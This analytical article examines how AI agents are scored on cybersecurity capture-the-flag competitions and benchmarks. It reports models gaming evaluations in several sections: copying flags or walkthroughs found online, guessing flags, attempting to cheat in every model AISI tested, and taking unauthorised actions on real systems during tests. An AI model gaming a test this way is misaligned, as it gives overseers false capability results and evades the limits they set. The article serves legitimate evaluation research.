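The rank also doesn't show how many challenges the model solved. GPT-5 solved ten across the three events, with at least one in each, so it solved at most eight at ASIS, where it came 25th. At BearcatCTF, an easier event held in February 2026, a team of AI agents took a similar place with far more solves. Qiushi reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that the agents ran unattended for a day, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams.

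### What a rank is worth

An agent that finishes in place r among N teams has beaten a share (N − r)/(N − 1) of the others. This share depends on which teams N includes. At ASIS, 715 teams registered, but the count of 368 includes only those that solved at least one challenge. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025 and reports both counts for PicoCTF, the high-school competition from which InterCode-CTF takes its challenges.

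| Result | Share beaten, counting teams with a solve | Share beaten, counting all teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 25th at ASIS | 93% of 368 | 97% of 715 |
| Claude, 297th at PicoCTF | 95% of 6,533 | 97% of 10,460 |

Hack The Box ran a competition between AI agents and people in spring 2025, and sources disagree about how many teams took part. Anthropic counts 161 teams, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper about an agent that competed, counts 163. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* gives 403 human teams. The best AI agent came 21st, ahead of 88% of the field by the smaller counts and about 95% by the largest.

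Many of the teams an agent beats in a live competition have barely taken part. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025 in which 958 human teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. An agent with a single solve would have beaten the 54% of these teams that solved nothing. Among all teams that attempted a challenge, those using AI agents had a solve rate 3.2 times the human teams' rate. Among teams that solved at least one, it was only 1.7 times as high (27% against 16%). The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

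Reworr and colleagues describe the ASIS result as outperforming 93% of human experts, but the competitors were teams. A team could be one student with a free evening or a large group of professionals working in shifts, and neither the scoreboard nor the solve times show how many hours each team worked. For one of the cryptography challenges, the median human time was 5 hours and 52 minutes and the fastest human team took 25 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for GPT-5. The human median is measured from the release of the challenge, so it includes time spent asleep or on other challenges, while GPT-5's time appears to cover only the model's own work.

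AI teams differ in effort too. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that one team in Palisade's earlier events spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for existing ones.

Agents' ranks also change during an event, and often fall. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS competition but finished 25th. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and came 39th. The agent in *Cybersecurity AI* was sixth after three hours of the Hack The Box event and 21st at the end. Agents solve what they can very quickly, and then people catch up on the harder challenges. A rank from the first few hours will therefore make an agent look better than its final rank would.

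An agent's results also depend on the choice of event. In April 2025, Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest competitions. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. A different model might have had a different result four months earlier or later. Still, a developer that reported only its PicoCTF results would have given a very misleading picture.

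### Human teams now use agents

Comparisons with human teams assume that those teams work without AI, which is less and less often the case. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that, in the company's 2026 competition for corporate security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent. These accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, and Hack The Box warns that their presence near the top doesn't prove that they caused the strong results. However, the count of agent accounts misses anyone who used a chatbot through an ordinary account. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024, although the challenges also changed.

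*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in public competitions. The top team at the Swiss event Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three it missed included a game on a physical console and a challenge that involved manipulating the organisers in person.

Agents have more trouble at other events. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), published in April, says that AI working alone can't solve most challenges at the hardest competitions, such as DEF CON. In July, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the finals of Codegate, a major Korean competition, according to 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) on the news site Newsway. This isn't necessarily worse than GPT-5's 25th place at ASIS, an open qualifier, because a final has a smaller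 and stronger field.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared agents with people who had AI help. They ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges and gave study participants an assistant that offered several models. They also tested four agents, each with three of the Claude models the assistant offered, for a total of 12 combinations. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $95.

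That rank belongs to the best of 12 combinations, picked after the results were known. The weakest scored 300 points. Each agent also had up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit that rose each time, from $3 to $5 to $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and would have put it first, but the human teams did not get a second chance at the challenges they had failed.

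Ranks are a poor way to track agents' progress. An agent that hasn't changed since 2025 would probably finish lower in 2026 because the other teams have better tools.

### The clock as a budget

A competition limits elapsed time, often called wall-clock time. This says little about how much work an agent can do. If c copies of a model work on a challenge for T seconds, and the provider's service produces s tokens per second for each, the total output is at most

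c × s × T

One copy of an agent can write 180,000 tokens in an hour at 50 tokens per second, and 360,000 at 100. Providers may be slower when they are busy, so the same agent can have a different token budget for the same challenge from one run to the next.

Running copies in parallel makes a bigger difference. Suppose an event has 20 challenges that each take an agent 30 minutes. One copy needs ten hours, while 20 copies finish in half an hour and use the same number of tokens. Several copies can also work on the same challenge. If each has a 20% chance of solving it within an hour, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. The scoreboard would show this pass@10 result as one solve by one team.

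After a university competition whose organisers had told them that AI was not much help, Macaulay and colleagues ran an agent that started a separate solver for each challenge. It solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes. Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude at once in the Hack The Box event, and suggests that one copy per challenge might have been faster still.

Hardware matters when a solution needs a long calculation. Lee and colleagues ran all their tests on one server with a six-core processor. On NYU CTF Bench, 870 of 3,024 attempts ended because a program hung or never returned control to the agent. Some of these programs were scripts that ran far beyond the time available and might have finished on a faster computer, while others were stuck in endless loops.

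When speed counts towards the score, small delays can change the ranking. In the Hack The Box event, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th overall and fourth among the eight AI teams. If it had solved the same challenges 32 minutes earlier, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

Teams can also spend more money to solve challenges faster. Include Security describes an event where solve speed decided ties and the winning team ran several models in parallel. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on models at one European competition in October 2025. That would pay for more than 2,600 attempts at the $3-per-attempt limit common in academic studies.

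Tang and colleagues removed the effect of parallel copies by adding up an agent's time on each challenge. They report that, on this measure, the best agent reached its score in about four hours, a fifth or less of the competition's length. But the average times they list for that agent add up to nearly 15 hours over the 17 challenges, while those for Claude Code, which came next, add up to about four. The four-hour figure may therefore leave out much of the time spent on failed challenges, or it may belong to Claude Code. Either way, it compares an agent's total working time with the elapsed time of a team whose members also work in parallel.

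### Live events against an old benchmark

Lee and colleagues used live events mainly to check whether scores on an old benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, can be trusted. Their system, CTFusion, ran three models in each of two existing agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, at five online competitions in July and August 2025. The published solve rates imply 176 live challenges in total. The same six combinations of model and agent also attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 per attempt.

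Entering six agents as six teams would have distorted the competition, but agents sharing one account could have seen which challenges the others had solved. CTFusion avoids both problems with a program between the agents and the competition. It keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the organisers see a single team.

The pass@3 results were:

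| Model | Agent | Live events | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

All six combinations did about twice as well on the old challenges. The gap of about eight points is probably not due to chance, since it is roughly 2.6 times its standard error even if the six results on each challenge count as one observation.

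Lee and colleagues point out that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is weaker evidence, because Gemini led Claude by only 22 solves to 18 in the live events.

The agents' live ranks were far below GPT-5's. At SekaiCTF, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA placed 651st among 1,054 teams with at least one solve, and the other five combinations earned no rank. GPT-5 was a newer model, but people also passed error messages on to it and it had no stated spending limit, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure progress between models.

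### Web search and prior knowledge

A model may know published solutions to old challenges from training, and an agent with internet access can also look them up during the test. Lee and colleagues tested for such lookups by adding web search to D-CIPHER and telling it to start each challenge with a search. They argue that human contestants also start by searching for similar problems.

On NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER's average pass@3 rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across three models and 180 challenges. The logs contained 71 cases of what Lee and colleagues call cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a published solution. These cases outnumber the 62 extra solves, so they could explain the entire gain. However, some of these attempts may have failed, and the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway. The US Center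 for AI Standards and Innovation has also found agents looking up solutions in its own tests.

To test whether solves depended on knowledge from training, Lee and colleagues told a version of D-CIPHER without web search to rely on its own reasoning and not on prior knowledge about the challenge. They ran this test only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Claude model was no longer available. The two models' average solve rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360).

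Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of D-CIPHER's success comes from remembered or reconstructed solutions, but the experiment can't establish that. A prompt can't make a model forget something, so some contamination may remain. The instruction might also discourage a model from using general security knowledge, which would lower its score on new challenges as well. The drop could also be due to chance, because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. Giving the same instruction in a live event would have been a useful control, because contamination could not explain a drop there.

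### Difficulty or contamination?

If the instruction did remove all the effects of contamination, D-CIPHER with these two models would still have scored 9.7% on the old benchmark and 5.4% in the live events. Contamination would then explain slightly less than half of the original 8.2-point gap, and the rest would most likely come from harder challenges.

Lee and colleagues tried to use CTFtime's weights to compare the difficulty of the live events with that of the competitions behind NYU CTF Bench. The live events averaged 39.64 and the benchmark's competitions 31.64, so the live events were somewhat harder by this measure. But the weights are based on participation, team placings and community votes, and they apply to whole events. An event with a high weight can contain easy challenges, and the weight doesn't measure how hard each challenge is for a language model.

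Lee and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data. The benchmark's challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and all three models were trained on data from 2024 or later, so the models could have seen the solutions. Nobody outside the companies can check which solutions they saw. Lee and colleagues therefore call their analysis suggestive and say they can't separate the two causes. The cleanest test would compare results on the same challenges before and after their solutions became public, using otherwise identical models, but such models rarely exist.

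### One chance per event

After a live event, contestants publish their solutions and organisers shut down the servers. The snakeCTF website closed so quickly that Reworr and colleagues could not find out how many teams had solved one of their three main challenges. An evaluator who has saved the files can rerun the challenges, but without the human teams, and a later model may have trained on the solutions.

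It is hard to tell how much of a result in a live competition is luck. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent that won a four-hour event at Florida State University in November 2025. The agent scored 215 points, and the next two teams scored 205 and 200. Its last solve came in the 233rd minute, so starting ten minutes later might have lost it first place. When the researchers repeated runs under identical conditions, the outcome changed on five of 15 challenges. They present the win as a single result that nobody has replicated.

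Evaluators can reduce the problem by running several copies of an agent separately during the event and reporting each one's score, which would give a pass@1 and some idea of its spread. CTFusion's separate records make this possible without adding teams to the scoreboard. The scores would still cover only one set of challenges. A fair comparison between two models requires entering both in the same event with the same limits, because challenges and opponents change from one event to the next.

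## Flags obtained without solving the challenge

A flag checker gives the same score to an agent that broke an encryption scheme and to one that found the answer on a web page. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its score on old challenges nearly doubled, and dozens of its attempts drew on published solutions. Hamin and Edelman call this evaluation cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to deceive anyone or breaking a stated rule.

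An agent can get a CTF flag without solving the challenge in four main ways:

- contamination in training: the model saw the flag or a written solution before the test and recalls it
- lookup: the agent finds the flag or a solution on the internet during the test
- leak: the test environment contains the flag somewhere the agent can read it without an attack
- guessing: the agent submits a plausible string that happens to be right

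Lookups, recall, leaked flags and guessing need different remedies. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a solution but not from recalling one. New challenges prevent recall, and they prevent lookups until somebody publishes a solution, but they can leak their flags as easily as old ones. Generating a random flag for every attempt defeats guessing and makes any remembered or published flag useless, but an agent that remembers or looks up the method can still use it to get the new flag.

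### CAISI's search through its own logs

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past agent evaluations for cheating. It had too many logs to read by hand, so it used language models to review them. CAISI gave each model the complete log, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to count and what to ignore (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

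Three models reviewed the logs. For each suspected case of cheating, a model output reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages, and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which the cheating had succeeded.

Intended solutions were especially useful for reviewing CTF logs, because organisers hide flags in so many ways that reviewers often mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers became much more reliable once they could compare the log with a written solution.

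CAISI found three cases on Cybench in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's older model o3 did. It found none for nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Hamin and Edelman estimate that such solves make up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

That average is of little use for estimating how much false solves raised GPT-5's score, because the number of attempts per challenge varied between models. Three false solves would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it had one attempt at each of the 40 challenges, and 0.75 points if it had ten.

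Rare shortcuts also inflate pass@k more than pass@1. Suppose an agent can't solve a challenge but finds its flag online in 3% of attempts. Its pass@1 on that challenge is 3% and its pass@30 is 60%.

CAISI also found a leak in its own setup, which is not among the four cases. Someone had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it. Running the evaluation offline would not have prevented this.

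All 14 models in that part of the analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. An agent with submissions to spare loses nothing by guessing, so guessing shows little about a model's skill.

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and that its figures show only what the tool detected, not how often each model cheats. Human checking removed false alarms among the successful cases but couldn't recover cases the reviewers had missed, so the true number of lookups is probably higher.

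A CTF's string comparison is harder to pass by accident than a check that looks for an effect on a server, because the agent must produce a secret. CAISI also examined logs from its version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must use a particular known flaw to cause such an effect. In 4.8% of those logs, the agent caused the effect without using the flaw and still received credit.

### Rules and corrections

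CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs. The agents that did so broke no stated rule, but their solves didn't measure what CAISI wanted to measure. If one model treats an unclear rule as permission and another does not, the gap between their scores partly reflects how they read the instructions. CAISI has since rewritten the rules for several of its benchmarks.

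Rules can also be too strict. On CVE-Bench, CAISI originally forbade agents to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable, as a human researcher would do so. Agents that obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it.

An evaluator who finds a false solve can discard the attempt or count it as a failure. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts when violations are rare and automatically failing them when violations are common. Suppose an agent attempts 40 challenges once each and solves 20, three of them by looking up the flag. Its score is 50% without a correction, 45.9% if the three attempts are discarded (17 of 37), and 42.5% if they count as failures (17 of 40). Discarding them is equivalent to assuming that the agent would have done as well on those three challenges as on the rest, which is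 optimistic if it looked for the answer because it was stuck.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

CAISI looked for known kinds of cheating, whereas Milner and colleagues examined every recovered flag for evidence that the agent had carried out an attack. In their August 2026 study, six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The researchers excluded 47 attempts they could not evaluate, and the rest produced 1,056 flags.

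The method orders the steps of each attempt by time and labels each one with a stage of a security test, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. It then finds where the flag first appears and which step first actually attacks the target. A solve counts as genuine if the attack comes first and the target then reveals the flag, and as undemonstrated if the target reveals the flag without an attack.

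Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judged every attempt, so that the results would not depend on a single judge that might favour models from its own family. The main figures use Claude's judgements, and the two judges gave similar results.

In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. People examined all of these and found that in 115 the agent had worked the flag out, for example by doing a calculation without running a program. Combining the reported totals with these human judgements gives the following breakdown:

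| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out in the environment | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the environment, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed, leaked through the agent's instructions or context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows and the exposed flags add up to 171 flags, or 16.2% of the total, which Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure was almost nine times as common as recall and lookup together, so an evaluator who checked only for contamination would have missed most of the unsupported flags.

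Exposure isn't always improper, however. In a beginner's challenge, opening the right file may be the whole puzzle, and Milner and colleagues accept that a real solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut. The label means the solve demonstrated little hacking ability, which may be due to the challenge itself.

Security researchers judged a sample of 92 cases again without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones, corresponding to 72 of 77 and 13 of 15, so the second figure is based on very few cases. If the same error rates applied to all the verdicts, about 50 genuine solves would become undemonstrated and about 20 would move the other way, raising the share of unsupported flags by roughly three percentage points.

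### Differences between benchmarks

The share of flags backed by an attack varied a great deal between benchmarks. These are the medians for the six models:

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered a flag | Flags backed by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench had the fewest recovered flags and the largest share of unsupported ones, at 31.0%. The connection faults mentioned earlier could explain both, because any flag an agent recovers without reaching the server must have come from somewhere else. Milner and colleagues describe one such false solve on Cybench and a similar one on InterCode-CTF, but they don't count how many other attempts had the problem.

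The 31.0% figure and CAISI's 0.3% on the same benchmark measure different things. CAISI counted confirmed lookups as a share of all logs, including failed attempts. Milner and colleagues counted every kind of unsupported flag as a share of recovered flags. Across their four benchmarks, lookups alone made up 8 of 1,388 usable attempts, or about 0.6%, which is close to CAISI's result.

### What happens to the scores

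When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. They report these falls as percentages, but the figures must be points because removing 286 of 1,056 solves is a relative fall of 27%, which is above the range. Dividing the 286 removed solves by all 1,388 attempts gives a fall of 20.6 points, which is within it.

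This criterion is harsh because it also rejects the 115 flags that the agents worked out correctly. An agent that decrypts a message in its reasoning has solved the puzzle, just like one that writes a script to do it. If those flags were counted, the average fall would be about 12 points.

The correction changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new scores, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on Hack The Box. Six models with similar scores can change places because of a few challenges, so the new order is weak evidence that any one of them relies on shortcuts more than the others. The benchmark explained far more of the variation than the model did.

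Different models often took different routes to the same flag, so removing a few bad challenges would not solve the problem. Of the 196 challenges on which at least one model recovered a flag, 40.3% had some recoveries that came from an attack and some that did not. Crediting flags that the agents had worked out lowered this share only to 33.2%. The environment exposed the flag to all six models on only five challenges.

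Milner and colleagues tried to detect unsupported solves automatically with a keyword search on the command that first produced the flag. The search marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished them. The same command can be careful analysis in one challenge and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it.

### Rewritten challenges and memorisation

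If a model learned a challenge's solution in training and carries it out step by step, the attempt can look genuine because the log will show a real attack followed by a real flag. *Capture the Flags* approaches this problem by rewriting known challenges so that they look different but work in the same way.

The study took 16 challenges written in the programming language Python, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. A known solution confirmed that each new version could still be solved. Nine models, four of them tested with two reasoning settings, attempted every version five times, which makes 24,960 attempts in total. The average solve rates included:

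| Version | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names in the code replaced | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| All four additions combined | 64.0% |
| Names replaced, then all four additions | 55.7% |
| Code made unreadable by an obfuscation program | 28.4% |

Replacing every name in the code lowered the models' scores by less than one point. The drop should have been larger if the models had depended on recognising familiar code, and the paper concludes that they can solve challenges despite superficial changes.

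The unreadable versions are a better test of whether the models had memorised the flags themselves. Rewriting the code doesn't change what a program does, so the flag should stay the same, and a model that had memorised it could submit it without reading the code. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied file, which still works when the code is unreadable. If the models always solved those three, their average on the other 13 was only about 12%. They therefore can't often have been submitting memorised flags.

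The models could still have learned the methods. All versions of a challenge share the same weakness, so a remembered approach works on all of them once the agent finds the relevant code. The study also used challenges that strong models already solved reliably, because a harder version of an unsolved challenge would show nothing. This limits the conclusion, since a remembered solution would probably make the most difference on the harder challenges that the study left out.

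The combined changes also created more work, so the fall to 64.0% isn't evidence of memorisation either. Tool calls almost doubled, from 4,440 on the originals to 8,776. Of the study's failures, 97.9% happened because the agent reached the 200,000-token limit and 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. A larger budget might have recovered some of the loss, so the results measure robustness only at that limit.

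Replacing names lowered the solve rate more when the code was already cluttered. The rate fell from 88.5% to 81.2% in the versions with redundant loops, and from 64.0% to 55.7% in the versions with all four additions. A likely reason is that meaningful names help an agent find the important lines quickly, which saves tokens.

### How often models attempt to cheat

CAISI noticed that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. AISI measured attempts to cheat in its own cyber evaluations, where the goal is also to find a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI used an automatic monitor to check the logs and found that every model it tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

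The rates, as given by Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a news report, were:

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating, out of 475 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the 475 attempts were independent, each rate would have a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The rates for the three OpenAI models would then be too close to tell apart, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error. Repeated attempts at the same challenges would make the uncertainty larger. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more.

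Subtracting these rates from a solve rate would not give the rate of legitimate solves, because they count attempts to cheat, including failed ones. An agent whose shortcut failed may have gone on to solve the challenge properly. The rates are also lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases even though AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified.

AISI also reviews logs by hand for its published capability results, and states that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. That is stronger assurance than most CTF evaluations offer, though it covers only cheating the reviewers could recognise. Asking the models would not be a good substitute, since they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

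Reviewing logs also takes time, and it can't always make a result reliable. AISI, for example, says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

### Internet access as a test condition

When an agent has internet access, its CTF score can reflect both its skill at solving challenges and its skill at finding other people's solutions. If newer models are better at searching, their scores on old challenges will rise even if their hacking ability stays the same. CAISI saw a hint of this when GPT-5 found Cybench flags online more often than o3 did, though the evidence is only four cases. The effect would be hard to notice in a chart of scores over time.

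There are still good reasons to allow internet access. In CAISI's logs, agents most often used the internet to install software. They also read documentation and consulted a public database of factorised numbers, which is useful in cryptography. Human contestants and attackers would normally do all of this. An agent without these tools may fail because of the test conditions, just as it may fail because of a small token budget.

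AISI gives a similar reason in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had allowed open internet access in its simulated networks to find out the most a model could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

This argument is strongest for tools and general knowledge. It is much weaker for published solutions, because an attacker facing a company's private system usually can't download a walkthrough of it. Full internet access therefore makes an old CTF more realistic by letting the agent look up tools and general knowledge, but less realistic by letting it find published solutions.

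CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but lets agents in cyber evaluations install software and visit an approved list of websites. Results then depend on which sites are approved. For example, a cryptography challenge may be easy for an agent that can consult a database of factorised numbers and very slow for one that can't. Two evaluators who both report "restricted internet access" may therefore have tested agents under different conditions.

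Evaluators don't always know that their test conditions differ. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from other evaluators' published logs while searching its own.

### Tighter access since summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during cyber evaluations. OpenAI says that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, whereas a series of CTF-style tests by Irregular was supposed to be offline but had access because of a configuration mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some of its tests had unintended internet access.

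Such a mistake matters for the scores as well as for safety. An evaluator who believes that a test was offline has no particular reason to check whether the agent looked up the answer, and will report the test conditions incorrectly.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, after finding logs in which Claude might have reached the internet. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and decided to stop allowing internet access by default and require a specific justification for it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had tightened its access controls, introduced monitoring during tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

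Results from before and after these changes may therefore come from different conditions, even if the model, challenges and token budget are the same. A lower score under the new rules could mean that the agent can no longer look up solutions, or that it can no longer download a tool it needs. The size of the effect will also vary between evaluations. AISI writes that its evaluations outside the simulated networks already had detailed network controls, so its ordinary CTF results may be less affected than its results on the simulated networks.

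Live monitoring can also change scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that would otherwise have tried a forbidden route, failed and then solved the challenge properly might now be stopped when it tries the forbidden route. If the evaluator counted the interrupted attempt as a failure, the agent's score would fall even though its ability to solve the challenge had not changed.

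## The setups side by side, and what a report should state

Evaluators differ on many settings, including internet access and monitoring. The table gives the main settings for 14 evaluations. "Not disclosed" means that the evaluator's published account of the test omits the setting.

| Evaluator | Challenges | Limit per attempt | Attempts and score | Submissions, tools and internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
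| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Cybench, 40 | 15 steps | 1, pass@1 | One submission; Linux commands; web search only in a separate test |
| Turtayev and colleagues, 2024 | InterCode-CTF, 85 of 100 | 30 steps | Up to 5, any success counts | Extra software packages; a planning step |
| Abramovich and colleagues (EnIGMA), 2025 | NYU CTF Bench, Cybench, Hack The Box | $3 | Share of challenges solved | Interactive security tools |
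| Reworr and colleagues, 2025 | Three live competitions | Not disclosed | Attempts not disclosed; rank among teams | ChatGPT or Codex, with some human help |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Private set | Not disclosed | 16, pass@12 | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Cybench, 35 to 39 of 40 | Not disclosed | 30 (10 for Mythos Preview), pass@1 | Kali Linux, a code editor, several terminals |
| CAISI, 2025 | Cybench, 40 | Not disclosed | Number varied by model | Bash and Python; open internet; no rule against lookups |
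| Princeton University's leaderboard, 2025 | Cybench, 40 | Not disclosed | 1 run for most agents | Costs listed; logs available to download |
| Seah and colleagues, 2026 | Cybench, 40; InterCode-CTF, 79 | 2.5 or 5 million tokens | 10, average | Bash and Python; a tool for giving up; no internet |
| Inspect Evals, 2026 | InterCode-CTF, 78 of 100 | 50 messages | Share of challenges solved | No internet |
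| McFadyen and colleagues, 2026 | AISI's own, 71 | 50 million tokens | 5, average at every lower limit | Feedback on success but not on partial progress |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 176 live; NYU CTF Bench, 180 | About $3 | Up to 3, pass@3 | Web search only in a separate test |
| Milner and colleagues, 2026 | 240 from four benchmarks | $3 | About 1 per model; share of flags recovered | D-CIPHER; a few flags came from online lookups |
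| Mayoral-Vilches, 2026 | Cybench, 171 subtasks | 5 steps; 200,000 input and 32,000 output tokens | 1, share of subtasks correct | Linux commands; agent sees the right answer after each subtask |

Eight of the 14 evaluations use Cybench, but they limit attempts in different units (steps, dollars or tokens), and some disclose no limit. The largest limit in the table, 50 million tokens, is about 400 times the 120,000 tokens that most models could use in the original Cybench tests.

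Converting one kind of limit into another takes an experiment. To compare their token budgets with published limits in turns or hours, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own agents had used on reaching those limits. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, and on TerminalBench, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million. They use these figures only as rough reference points, since a different scaffold would use tokens at a different rate.

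### Two misleading comparisons

In November 2025, OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its CTF test, and Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench. On a chart of "CTF scores", Anthropic's model would appear six points ahead.

OpenAI's figure is a pass@12, while Anthropic's is a pass@1. OpenAI's result is consistent with any pass@1 from 7% to 76%. Since pass@12 can't be lower than pass@1, Opus 4.5 would have scored at least 82% on OpenAI's metric. Either company could remove this difference by publishing the number of successes on each challenge.

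The difference in challenges is a bigger problem. OpenAI used a private set and Anthropic used 39 public challenges from Cybench, and nobody can tell which set was harder without running the same model on both. Contamination is also more likely on Cybench because many of its challenges have published solutions.

Neither company disclosed its limit per attempt, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could also use compaction, so one agent may have had far more tokens than the other. Anthropic also corrected errors in its grading and revised Opus 4.5's score to 89% on 35 challenges. The six-point gap is therefore no evidence that either model was better at hacking.

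Scores on the same benchmark can be just as misleading. Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved 95% of its InterCode-CTF challenges in 2024. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% in the Inspect Evals version. A reader who compared only these two scores could wrongly conclude that AI made no progress in more than a year.

| Difference | Turtayev and colleagues | Inspect Evals | Could raw data correct it? |
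|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 85 | 78 | Yes, by scoring only those that both used |
| Attempts | Up to five | Apparently one, since 93.6% is exactly 73 of 78 | Yes, by scoring only first attempts |
| Limit | 30 steps | 50 messages, or about 25 steps | Mostly, by ignoring flags found after step 25 |
| Scaffold | Adjusted on these challenges | Ready-made | No |
| Contamination | Older models | A newer model, which may have seen more published solutions | No |

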